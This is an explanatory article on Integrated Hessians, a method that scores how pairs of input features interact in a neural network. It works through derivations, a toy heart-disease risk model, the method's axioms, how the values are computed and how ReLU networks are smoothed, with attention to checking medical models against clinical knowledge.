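# Integrated Hessians and Checking Medical Models Against Known Clinical Patterns

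## What does an ordinary feature attribution leave out?

Integrated Hessians explains a neural network's prediction by giving each pair of input features a number for how the two act together in the model. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, built it on an older method, Integrated Gradients, which scores features one at a time and so doesn't show how they act together. Researchers can use the pair scores to compare what a medical model has learned with what clinicians already know about a disease.

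### A risk model as a function

A trained risk model is a function that takes a list of numbers about a patient, $x$, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and sex (coded as 0 or 1), and returns a single number, $f(x)$. What follows requires only that someone can feed the model inputs and measure how its output responds.

Many risk models that output a probability $p$ add up contributions on the log-odds scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert to a probability only at the end. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% to about −4.6. In logistic regression, a standard tool for medical risk scores, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so in the simplest version a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. Probabilities can't generally be added this way, because they must stay between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes one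 patient from 1% to 2.7% and another from 50% to 73%, so any statement about how much a feature adds must specify the scale.

A feature attribution is a number for each input feature saying how much it contributed to one prediction. In a weighted sum, this is the feature's weight multiplied by its value. A neural network has no single weight per feature, and the nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. These rates depend on the input values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on it is also zero, although the feature is the only reason the output is 1. The same problem would occur if a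 model's predicted risk levelled off at high cholesterol.

We can resolve this by asking what the prediction is being compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly imagine the situation without that cause. Attribution methods make this comparison explicit with a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features. The baseline might be a black picture for an image, or someone with average values for a patient, though choosing one is harder and is discussed later.

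Integrated Gradients walks in a straight line from the baseline to the patient and adds up each feature's gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the path, and the factor in front is how much that feature changes from baseline to patient. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, as it should be.

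Take a function of two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2). The gradient for $x_1$ is 3 everywhere and $x_1$ travels 1, so $\phi_1 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2x_2$, which grows from 0 to 4 along the line and averages 2, and $x_2$ travels 2, so $\phi_2 = 4$. The two attributions sum to 7, exactly the difference between $f(1,2) = 7$ and $f(0,0) = 0$. (Multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature values would have given 3 and 8, which overshoots.)

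That the sum comes out right is no accident of the example. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to each feature's gradient times the distance it has to travel, summed over the features. Integrating that rate from one end of the line to the other gives the total change in the output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The resulting property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

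Economists had used the same formula since the 1970s, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight-line version meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers then found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four repaired sets of requirements, each of which only the straight-line version meets within a stated class of methods. This work supports the method but doesn't settle what it can express.

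### When effects do not add

In the example above, each attribution is easy to interpret. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output, and moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 adds 4, regardless of the other feature's value.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses $f = x_1 x_2$ as its running example, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the line from the baseline to the input, both features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for $x_1$, which is $x_2$, averages ½, and so does the gradient for $x_2$. Each feature gets half the credit, and the total is 1, as completeness requires.

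The function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ also has attributions of ½ and ½ at (1, 1). If the features are two risk factors, removing either one from a patient who has both lowers the score from 1 to ½ under the averaging model and to 0 under the product model. Someone deciding whether it is worth removing one risk factor would want to know which model they had, but the attributions are the same for both.

A feature can receive an attribution of zero even when the output depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros. All along the line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so it receives all the credit and $x_2$ receives none. Yet setting $x_2$ back to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A related method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the features on, gives them ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues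 thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, which seems right, because a single number per feature cannot show that both were necessary.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for $x_1 x_2$ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only $x_2$ changes, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Sarpong and Commey treat both results as correct answers to different questions. A reader cannot tell from either result alone that the function is a product.

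All of these functions except the average contain an interaction. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two features interact in a function if the change in output from altering one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, the function is a sum of two functions, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second.

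For features that are either present or absent, there is a simple test. Take the effect of the first feature when the second is present, $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$, and subtract its effect when the second is absent, $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. Rearranged, that is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is the mixed difference, which epidemiologists call the interaction contrast. It is zero when the two effects add. A positive value means the two together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means they raise it by less (or lower it by more). The table shows it for four small models, each with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

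| Model | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Attributions | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The third row is "exclusive or", a function that is high when exactly one feature is present. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to compute it and used the result to motivate their method. Integrated Gradients gave both features zero attribution when both were on and when both were off, although two large effects had cancelled in the first case and there were no effects in the second.

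Many clinical features, such as age or blood pressure, are not simply on or off. For these the mixed difference has a continuous counterpart, the second mixed partial derivative,

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The mixed partial derivative measures how fast the gradient for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. It is the limit of the mixed difference divided by the product of the step sizes, as the steps shrink to zero. Conversely, integrating the derivative over a rectangle of feature values gives the mixed difference between the rectangle's corners.

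The Hessian matrix is a square table of these derivatives, with one row and one column per feature. It is symmetric for ordinary smooth functions because the order of differentiation does not matter. The diagonal entries describe how the output curves as a single feature changes, and the off-diagonal entries describe interactions between pairs of features. For $3x_1 + x_2^2$, the only non-zero entry is a 2 on the diagonal, so the function is curved but has no interaction. For $x_1 x_2$, the diagonal entries are zero and both off-diagonal entries are 1.

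A Hessian computed only at the patient's data point has the same weakness as a gradient computed only there. Janizek and colleagues note that their exclusive-or network is flat around every data point, so its Hessian is zero at all of them, even though the features interact strongly between those points. Their method, Integrated Hessians, therefore accumulates second derivatives along the path from the baseline to the patient's data point.

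### Three things called an interaction

So far "interaction" has meant a property of a function. Medical readers will also know the word as a term for a statistical pattern in patients and for something that happens in the body, and the three meanings are easy to confuse.

An interaction in the model is a fact about $f$ alone, so we can establish it by querying the model, even on combinations of features that no real patient has. Integrated Hessians measures this kind of interaction.

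An interaction in the data describes how often an outcome occurs in groups of people. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The mixed difference in risk is about +3 percentage points, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. On the log-odds scale, the same four figures give a mixed difference of about −0.22, so the combined effect is smaller than that sum. Likewise, an interaction found in a neural network's log-odds output may shrink, vanish or change sign in its probabilities.

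A model can also contain an interaction that the population lacks. Friedman and Popescu warn that this can happen even in a highly accurate model when features are strongly correlated. Suppose that risk really depends on the square of body mass index (BMI), and that waist circumference, put on the same scale, is nearly always equal to BMI. Then BMI times waist circumference, which is an interaction between the two measurements, fits the records about as well as BMI squared, so the data give little reason to prefer one over the other.

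Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made a similar distinction for ordinary attributions, between explaining the model and explaining the data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in a US health survey without using body mass index (BMI). An attribution method that breaks the correlations between features gave BMI no credit, while one that preserves them gave it some. They think neither method is wrong. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the biology and may have little interest in the particular model.

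To say that two exposures interact biologically is to make a claim about mechanism, for instance that they physically act on each other to produce disease. Statistics on outcomes do not settle such a claim. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The mixed difference is therefore +0.04 percentage points, even though neither exposure changes what the other does. On a logarithmic scale of risk the mixed difference is zero, which matches the mechanism in this example, but they show that the match fails for other mechanisms. The epidemiological reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of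 Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* also cautions that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism.

A network can predict well on past records while relying on combinations of features that would lead to wrong predictions for new patients. Medical modellers therefore want to compare the interactions in a model with established findings. Where clinicians already know how two factors combine, a mismatch is a reason to examine the model more closely, and a match is some evidence that its correct predictions have a sound basis.

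## What do Integrated Hessians measure?

Integrated Gradients gives a feature one attribution for one patient and a different attribution for another, so the attribution is itself a function of the inputs. Janizek and colleagues built their method on this observation. If the attribution of feature $i$ is a function, then Integrated Gradients can explain that function too, by giving each feature $j$ a share of it:

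$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j(\phi_i(x))$$

When $i$ and $j$ are different features, this is their interaction value. When they are the same feature, it is the self term.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented model of heart disease risk with two yes/no features. The feature $c$ is 1 if the patient has calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart, and $w$ is 1 if the patient is a woman.

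$$\text{log-odds} = -1 + 2c - 0.5w - 0.8cw$$

In this model, calcium raises the log-odds by 2 for a man and by 1.2 for a woman. The baseline is a man without calcium, (0, 0), and the patient is a woman with calcium, (1, 1). The log-odds rise from −1 for the baseline to −0.3 for the patient (in probabilities, from 27% to 43%), which leaves a difference of 0.7 to divide up.

Start with the ordinary attributions, but work them out for any patient $(c, w)$ instead of only this one. The gradient for calcium is $2 - 0.8w$. On the line from the baseline to the patient, $w$ averages half its final value, so the gradient averages $2 - 0.4w$. Calcium travels a distance $c$. Hence

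$$\phi_c(c, w) = 2c - 0.4cw$$

and the same steps for the other feature give $\phi_w(c, w) = -0.5w - 0.4cw$. For our patient these come to 1.6 and −0.9, which sum to 0.7.

Integrated Hessians then treats $\phi_c$ as the model to explain. Its gradient for $w$ is $-0.4c$. Along the line, $c$ rises from 0 to 1 and averages ½, so being a woman contributes −0.2 to calcium's attribution. The gradient for $c$ is $2 - 0.4w$, which averages 1.8, so calcium contributes 1.8. Doing the same to $\phi_w$ gives −0.2 for calcium and −0.7 for being a woman.

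| | Calcium | Woman | Row sum = attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Woman | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Column sum | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0.7 |

The diagonal holds the self terms, and the interaction value appears twice. That value is −0.2, a quarter of the −0.8 coefficient on $cw$, because the method spreads the product's effect evenly over all four cells. A later section discusses this even split.

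### The general formula

For a neural network nobody can write down $\phi_i$ as a tidy expression, but the same two steps work. Integrated Gradients needs the gradient of $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$. Recall that $\phi_i$ is the distance $x_i - x'_i$ times an average gradient along the path. If $j$ is a different feature, the distance doesn't depend on $x_j$, so only the average changes. Moving $x_j$ by one unit moves the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path by only $\alpha$ units, which brings out a factor of $\alpha$:

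$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The second application averages this gradient over the line from the baseline to the patient. At a fraction $\beta$ of the way along, feature $i$ has travelled only $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$, which brings out a factor of $\beta$. The inner path now stops at that intermediate point, so a fraction $\alpha$ of the inner path is a fraction $\alpha\beta$ of the full one. Putting these together gives the formula for $i \neq j$:

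$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

(Readers who check this against the appendix of Janizek and colleagues will find minus signs in the substitution step where there should be plus signs. Their final formula is correct.)

The two distances in front put the result in the units of the model's output, here log-odds. They also make a feature's interaction value with every other feature zero when that feature is at its baseline. In the toy model, the baseline is a man, so the interaction value between calcium and sex is exactly zero for every man.

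For the self term, $i = j$, the distance $x_i - x'_i$ does depend on the feature being varied. The product rule then gives an extra part containing the ordinary gradient:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

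Without the first-order part, a purely linear model's self terms would be zero, because all its second derivatives are zero, and so they would not match its attributions. In the earlier example $f = 3x_1 + x_2^2$, at (1, 2) with a baseline of zeros, the first-order part supplies the whole attribution of 3 for $x_1$. For $x_2$, the first-order and second-order parts are each 2, which add up to the attribution of 4.

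Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, derived the same formulas by treating attribution as an operation that, like differentiation, turns one function into another. To check the formulas numerically, they fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 samples from a known function of eight inputs that included terms such as $x_5x_6$ and $3x_1x_2x_3$. They then computed the pair values from the second-derivative formulas and, separately, by applying Integrated Gradients twice. With both methods, the values for each feature's pairs summed to approximately the attribution that Integrated Gradients gave that feature directly, and the pairs with non-zero values matched the interactions in the known function.

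### Which part of the path counts most

The double integral is simpler than it looks. The variables $\alpha$ and $\beta$ enter only through their product, so we can call the product $t$ and integrate over that instead. For a fixed $\beta$, substitute $\alpha = t/\beta$, so that $t$ runs from 0 to $\beta$. Then swap the order of integration. The remaining integral over $\beta$ is

$$\int_t^1 \frac{d\beta}{\beta} = -\ln t$$

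and the interaction value becomes a single integral along the path:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 (-t\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,dt$$

The method takes the mixed partial derivative at each point on the straight line from the baseline to the patient and weights it by $-t\ln t$. This weight is zero at both ends and peaks at $t = 1/e$, about 37% of the way along. About 60% of the weight lies in the first half of the path and only 2% in the last tenth.

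Two opposing effects produce this shape. Every inner path starts at the baseline and most stop short of the patient, so the calculation includes points near the baseline more often, which gives the factor $-\ln t$. The factor $t$ reduces the weight of those points, because near the baseline neither feature has moved far enough for a change in one to matter much to the attribution of the other.

Integrated Gradients, by contrast, weights all points on the path equally. Integrated Hessians gives no weight to the Hessian at the patient's own data point, so two features that interact only for inputs very close to the patient's would get a small interaction value, even if the interaction there were strong.

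The total area under the weight is ¼, so if the mixed partial derivative is constant, the interaction value is a quarter of that constant times the two distances. In the toy model, where the derivative is constant, this gives −0.8 × ¼ = −0.2.

The self term simplifies in the same way:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 (-\ln t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1 (-t\ln t)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,dt$$

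with the derivatives taken at $x' + t(x - x')$. Its first part is Integrated Gradients with an uneven weight along the path, an instance of what *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls path-weighted integrated gradients. The weight $-\ln t$ has an area of 1 and is largest near the baseline. If the model has only one feature, integrating the second part by parts cancels the uneven weighting exactly and leaves $f(x) - f(x')$, as it should.

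### The axioms and the reasons for them

Janizek and colleagues list properties they think every interaction method should have, which they call axioms, and show that Integrated Hessians has them. Most follow quickly from the corresponding properties of Integrated Gradients.

Interaction completeness requires all the entries, self terms included, to sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

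$$\sum_i\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from applying completeness to $\phi_i$ instead of $f$. The entries in row $i$ must sum to $\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')$. At the baseline, feature $i$ has not changed, so $\phi_i(x') = 0$ and the row sums to the attribution $\phi_i(x)$. Summing the rows then gives the total, $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is useful because it puts the interaction values on the same scale as the model's output. A raw second derivative of −0.8 could be large or small depending on the units of the features, but an interaction value of −0.2 can be compared directly with the total of 0.7 log-odds.

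If a feature's interaction values with all other features are zero, its self term equals its attribution. Janizek and colleagues call this self-completeness, and it follows from the row sums. On a model that simply adds up its features, the method therefore agrees with Integrated Gradients and adds no information. The axiom doesn't imply that the self term is the effect a feature has alone, although Janizek and colleagues call it the main effect. In the toy model, calcium alone raises the log-odds by 2, but its self term is 1.8.

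Interaction sensitivity covers the case where the patient differs from the baseline in only two features and the predictions differ. The whole difference must then go to those two:

$$\Gamma_{ii} + \Gamma_{jj} + 2\Gamma_{ij} = f(x) - f(x')$$

All other entries must be zero. A method that failed this would credit features that hadn't changed. The toy model is such a case, with 1.8 − 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.7. The axiom constrains only the sum, so a method could divide the 0.7 quite differently among the self terms and the interaction and still satisfy it.

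Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same interaction values, even if their weights differ. Integrated Hessians meets this requirement because it uses only the function's derivatives. An earlier method, Neural Interaction Detection, infers interactions from the weights of a network's first layer, so it can give different answers for two networks that make identical predictions. If someone used it to check a medical model, the result could depend partly on details that don't affect any patient's prediction.

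Linearity requires the interaction values of a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' interaction values. If a hospital averages the log-odds from five networks, it can average their interaction values too, provided those were also computed for the log-odds. Linearity also makes simple models easy to work out by hand, one term at a time. In the toy model, $2c$ adds 2 to calcium's self term, $-0.5w$ adds −0.5 to $w$'s self term, and the constant adds nothing.

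The first of two symmetry axioms applies when swapping two features never changes the model's output, for instance if the model uses the left-arm and right-arm blood pressure readings only as an average. If the two readings are equal both for the patient and in the baseline, they must have the same interaction value with any third feature, such as age. The second axiom, interaction symmetry, requires that $\Gamma_{ij} = \Gamma_{ji}$. This holds when the second derivatives are continuous, as they are in networks built from smooth functions. Many networks instead use a function with a sharp corner and need an adjustment before the method works on them.

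### Other methods satisfy the same axioms

A list of axioms is most persuasive when only one method can satisfy it, but Janizek and colleagues don't claim this for Integrated Hessians. They credit the same properties to the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which switches features fully on or off instead of moving them gradually. On the toy model, that index gives 2 to calcium, −0.5 to being a woman and −0.8 to the pair. These values also sum to 0.7, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either method. The Integrated Hessians interaction value here is one quarter the size of the Shapley–Taylor value, and *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) proves that this ratio holds exactly for one kind of image-comparison network.

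Janizek and colleagues see an advantage in each method. The Shapley–Taylor index never gives part of a pair's interaction to either feature alone, but in their view it lacks the link between interactions and attributions that row sums provide in Integrated Hessians. They call the choice between these advantages subjective. The advantage of Integrated Hessians now looks doubtful, because Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that Shapley interactions also add up to attributions, called Shapley values, if each feature receives half of the interaction for every pair it belongs to. In the toy model, this gives 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 for calcium and −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 for being a woman, the same attributions as before.

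The uniqueness theorem for Integrated Hessians assumes a particular rule for dividing up a product of powers, such as $x_1^a x_2^b$, with a baseline of zeros. The rule divides the product in the proportions of the terms in $(a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$, with $a^2$ going to the first self term, $b^2$ to the second and $2ab$ to the pair. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove that only Integrated Hessians follows this rule, is linear, and behaves consistently as polynomials approximate a smooth function more and more closely. This helps with calculation because it reduces any such function to its polynomial terms, but anyone who doubts that the rule is the right way to divide a product will not accept the theorem's premise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it improbable that one best method exists, and recommend choosing according to the application.

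In their survey, Sarpong and Commey cite Theorem 1 of Janizek and colleagues as showing that Integrated Hessians is the only method consistent with the axioms of Integrated Gradients. This appears to be a mistake. Theorem 1 bounds the number of points along the path needed to approximate the values to a given accuracy, for a network with one layer. The only other numbered theorem in Janizek and colleagues' paper is about a rival method. Sarpong and Commey may mean that applying Integrated Gradients to its own output gives only one formula. That is true, but it follows from the definition and gives no reason to prefer that definition to another.

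The survey also describes the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs as an approximation to Integrated Hessians. This isn't true in general, because in the toy model the two methods give the pair different amounts even when both are calculated exactly.

### Two ways of reporting the same result

Because $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$ are equal, some authors report one of them and others report their sum, the pair total. Janizek and colleagues report $\Gamma_{ij}$, which their plots show in two cells of a square grid. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include a factor of 2 in the formula to report the pair total. For the toy model, $\Gamma_{ij}$ is −0.2 and the pair total is −0.4.

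Either $\Gamma_{ij}$ or the pair total can be reported, but mixing them causes errors. A completeness check using $\Gamma_{ij}$ must add up every cell of the grid, while one using pair totals must count each pair once. Comparisons between an interaction and a self term should use the pair total, since a single $\Gamma_{ij}$ is only half of the interaction attributed to the pair.

In the exclusive-or network from the previous section, Integrated Hessians gave each feature a self term of 5.48 when both were on, with an interaction value of −5.48 between them. Counting the interaction once would wrongly imply that the output had risen by 5.48. Counting it twice gives −10.96, which cancels the two self terms and correctly leaves the output at its baseline value.

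The method also gives different values for the two models that have the same attributions. For $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the self terms are ½ each and the interaction value is 0. For $x_1x_2$, all four cells are ¼.

### Two readings of an interaction value

Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ij}$ in two ways, as the effect on the output of combining two features and as an explanation of one feature's importance in terms of the other.

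Integrated Hessians satisfies completeness, meaning that its entries add up to the change in the model's output. This supports reading the total of a pair's entries as a joint effect, since that total is the part of the change that the method assigns to the pair. In one example from the Integrated Hessians paper, a language model judges whether film reviews are positive. In the phrase "painfully funny", "painfully" has a negative attribution, but its interaction with "funny" is strongly positive. The combination makes the review sound better than the separate words would suggest.

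The interpretation in terms of importance follows directly from the definition, and the rows of the grid show it. Another review praises a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast". The self term for "nonprofessional" is negative, but the word's attribution is positive because its interactions with the surrounding words outweigh the self term. Similarly, calcium's attribution of 1.6 in the toy model consists of 1.8 from calcium itself and −0.2 from the patient being a woman.

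Calcium matters 0.4 less for a woman than for a man, not 0.2 less, since its attribution is 1.6 for a woman with calcium and 2 for a man with calcium. The method gives −0.2 because it moves both features from the baseline together, and so assigns half of the −0.4 difference to calcium itself.

Baniecki and colleagues propose a measure that makes the comparison directly. They hold one feature at the patient's value, change the other from its baseline to the patient's value, and record how the first feature's attribution changes. The result can depend on which feature they hold fixed. For $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the attribution of $x_1$ by ⅓, while changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the attribution of $x_2$ by ⅔. Integrated Hessians gives 2/9 in both directions.

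An interaction value therefore can't show which feature modifies the other. The −0.2 for sex and calcium is equally consistent with sex modifying the importance of calcium, as a clinician might put it, and with calcium modifying the importance of sex.

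## How are the values computed, and against which baseline?

The formulas for interaction values contain integrals that nobody can solve by hand for a real network. Janizek and colleagues therefore approximate them by averaging over a limited number of points between the baseline and the patient. One version of the procedure, for a single patient and a single baseline, goes like this:

1. Draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiply them to get $t$.
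2. Go a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the patient and compute the Hessian there.
3. Multiply every entry of that Hessian by $t$.
4. Repeat $k$ times and average the results.
5. Multiply the average for features $i$ and $j$ by the two distances, $(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)$.
6. For the self terms, also average feature $i$'s gradient over the same points, multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$, and add it on.
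7. Add up the whole table and compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$.

Products of two random numbers fall near 0 more often than near 1, which is why the path is weighted unevenly, as described in the previous section. Automatic differentiation, a standard feature of neural network software, computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule to each operation in the network. These derivatives are exact apart from rounding, so for a smooth network the error comes from using a finite number of points.

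Janizek and colleagues report that around 50 points are enough for most problems, and that they generally needed fewer than 300 to approximately satisfy completeness. Larger models and inputs with more features need more points. The team used 200 for tables of patient data and 256 for sentences.

In the toy model of calcium and sex, the true interaction value is −0.2. The typical error is about 0.025 with 50 random points and about 0.01 with 300. That is accurate enough to find a strong interaction, but a value of −0.01 from the same run could easily be noise.

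Janizek and colleagues also give a version with evenly spaced points, in which $t$ runs over all products of two values from $1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1$. As printed, the formula uses the far end of each small interval, which shifts the points towards the patient. With a 7 × 7 grid (49 points), the toy model's interaction value is −0.26 and the whole table sums to 0.46 instead of 0.7. Using the midpoints gives exactly −0.2 and 0.7. The completeness check in step 7 reveals the mistake here, but it can miss errors that cancel. A stricter check compares each row's sum with that feature's Integrated Gradients attribution.

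### What it costs

Janizek and colleagues report that computing the interactions between every pair of $d$ features with $k$ points takes $O(kd^2)$ computation, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work. Exact Shapley-based methods evaluate the model on every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

To compare running times, they explained 1,000 samples on five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. With 500 features, even approximating one Shapley method with only 200 random samples would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, so they did not finish the run. Integrated Hessians was also faster than several cruder methods, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

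This advantage matters less for a typical clinical risk model. With 13 features there are only 8,192 subsets, and a small network can evaluate all of them in moments. Someone checking a model against a known clinical pattern may need the interaction value for only one pair of features. Automatic differentiation can compute a single row of the Hessian, which is enough to get that value and to check the sum of one feature's interaction values against its attribution.

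A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so its Hessian has more than 22 billion entries at every point on the path. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) avoid computing most of these entries in *H-Sets*. They start from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients attribution, compute only that pixel's row, and keep the pixels whose second derivatives exceed a threshold. They then repeat this from the pixels they have kept, building a group of up to 2,000 pixels.

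On ImageNet photographs, finding and scoring five such groups of pixels took 16 to 46 seconds per image on average, depending on the network. Integrated Gradients took a quarter of a second or less. Mehrotra and colleagues save time by computing second derivatives only at the image itself, but these can vanish where the network is flat. They therefore use the Hessian only to find the groups, and score them with a method based on gradients along a path.

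### Networks with sharp corners

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in each neuron. It passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The graph of such a network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece, so every second derivative is zero there, and on a crease the second derivative does not exist.

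The function $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. Its mixed difference is 1, so the features interact. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the crease only at its halfway point, and the Hessian is zero everywhere else, so the procedure above would give an interaction value of exactly 0. The completeness check would fail because the table would sum to about 0.31 instead of 1.

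Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU, after training, with a smooth function called SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

(Their paper prints $-\beta z$ in the exponent, which would turn the curve back to front.) The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely SoftPlus follows ReLU. A large $\beta$ gives a tight bend and a small one a gentle curve. The network needs no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite earlier work proving that the replacement changes a network's outputs and ordinary attributions very little. How little depends on $\beta$, as the example shows:

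| Version of the model | Output with one feature present | Mixed difference | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| ReLU, as the limit of large $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

At $\beta = 1$, smoothing removes three-quarters of the interaction. A completeness check does not detect this, because the output rises by exactly 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in every row. A better safeguard is to compare the smoothed network's predictions with the original's, including for patients who have only one of the two risk factors.

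A very large $\beta$, by contrast, turns the second derivative into a tall, narrow spike at the crease. At $\beta = 100$, the spike covers about 2% of the path in this example, so fifty evenly spaced points might hit it once or miss it.

Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points for a network with one layer. To bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with $d$ features, it is enough to use a number of points of order

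$$\frac{d\beta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

so doubling $\beta$ quadruples the bound. It leaves out the size of the network's weights and the distance from baseline to patient, so it can't supply an actual number for a given model. For deeper networks they have experiments instead. They built networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and random weights, and set $\beta$ to 1, 5, 10 and 20. The completeness error shrank faster at smaller values of $\beta$, with a larger difference in the deeper network.

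Modellers can avoid the replacement by training with a smooth activation function. Janizek and colleagues trained their heart disease network with SoftPlus, so its interaction values describe the network that makes the predictions rather than a smoothed copy.

### An objection to SoftPlus

SoftPlus smooths each neuron separately, and the effects pass through all the later layers. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues object in *SmoothHess* (2023) that this gives little control over how the whole network is smoothed, and that the smoothing can be uneven across directions.

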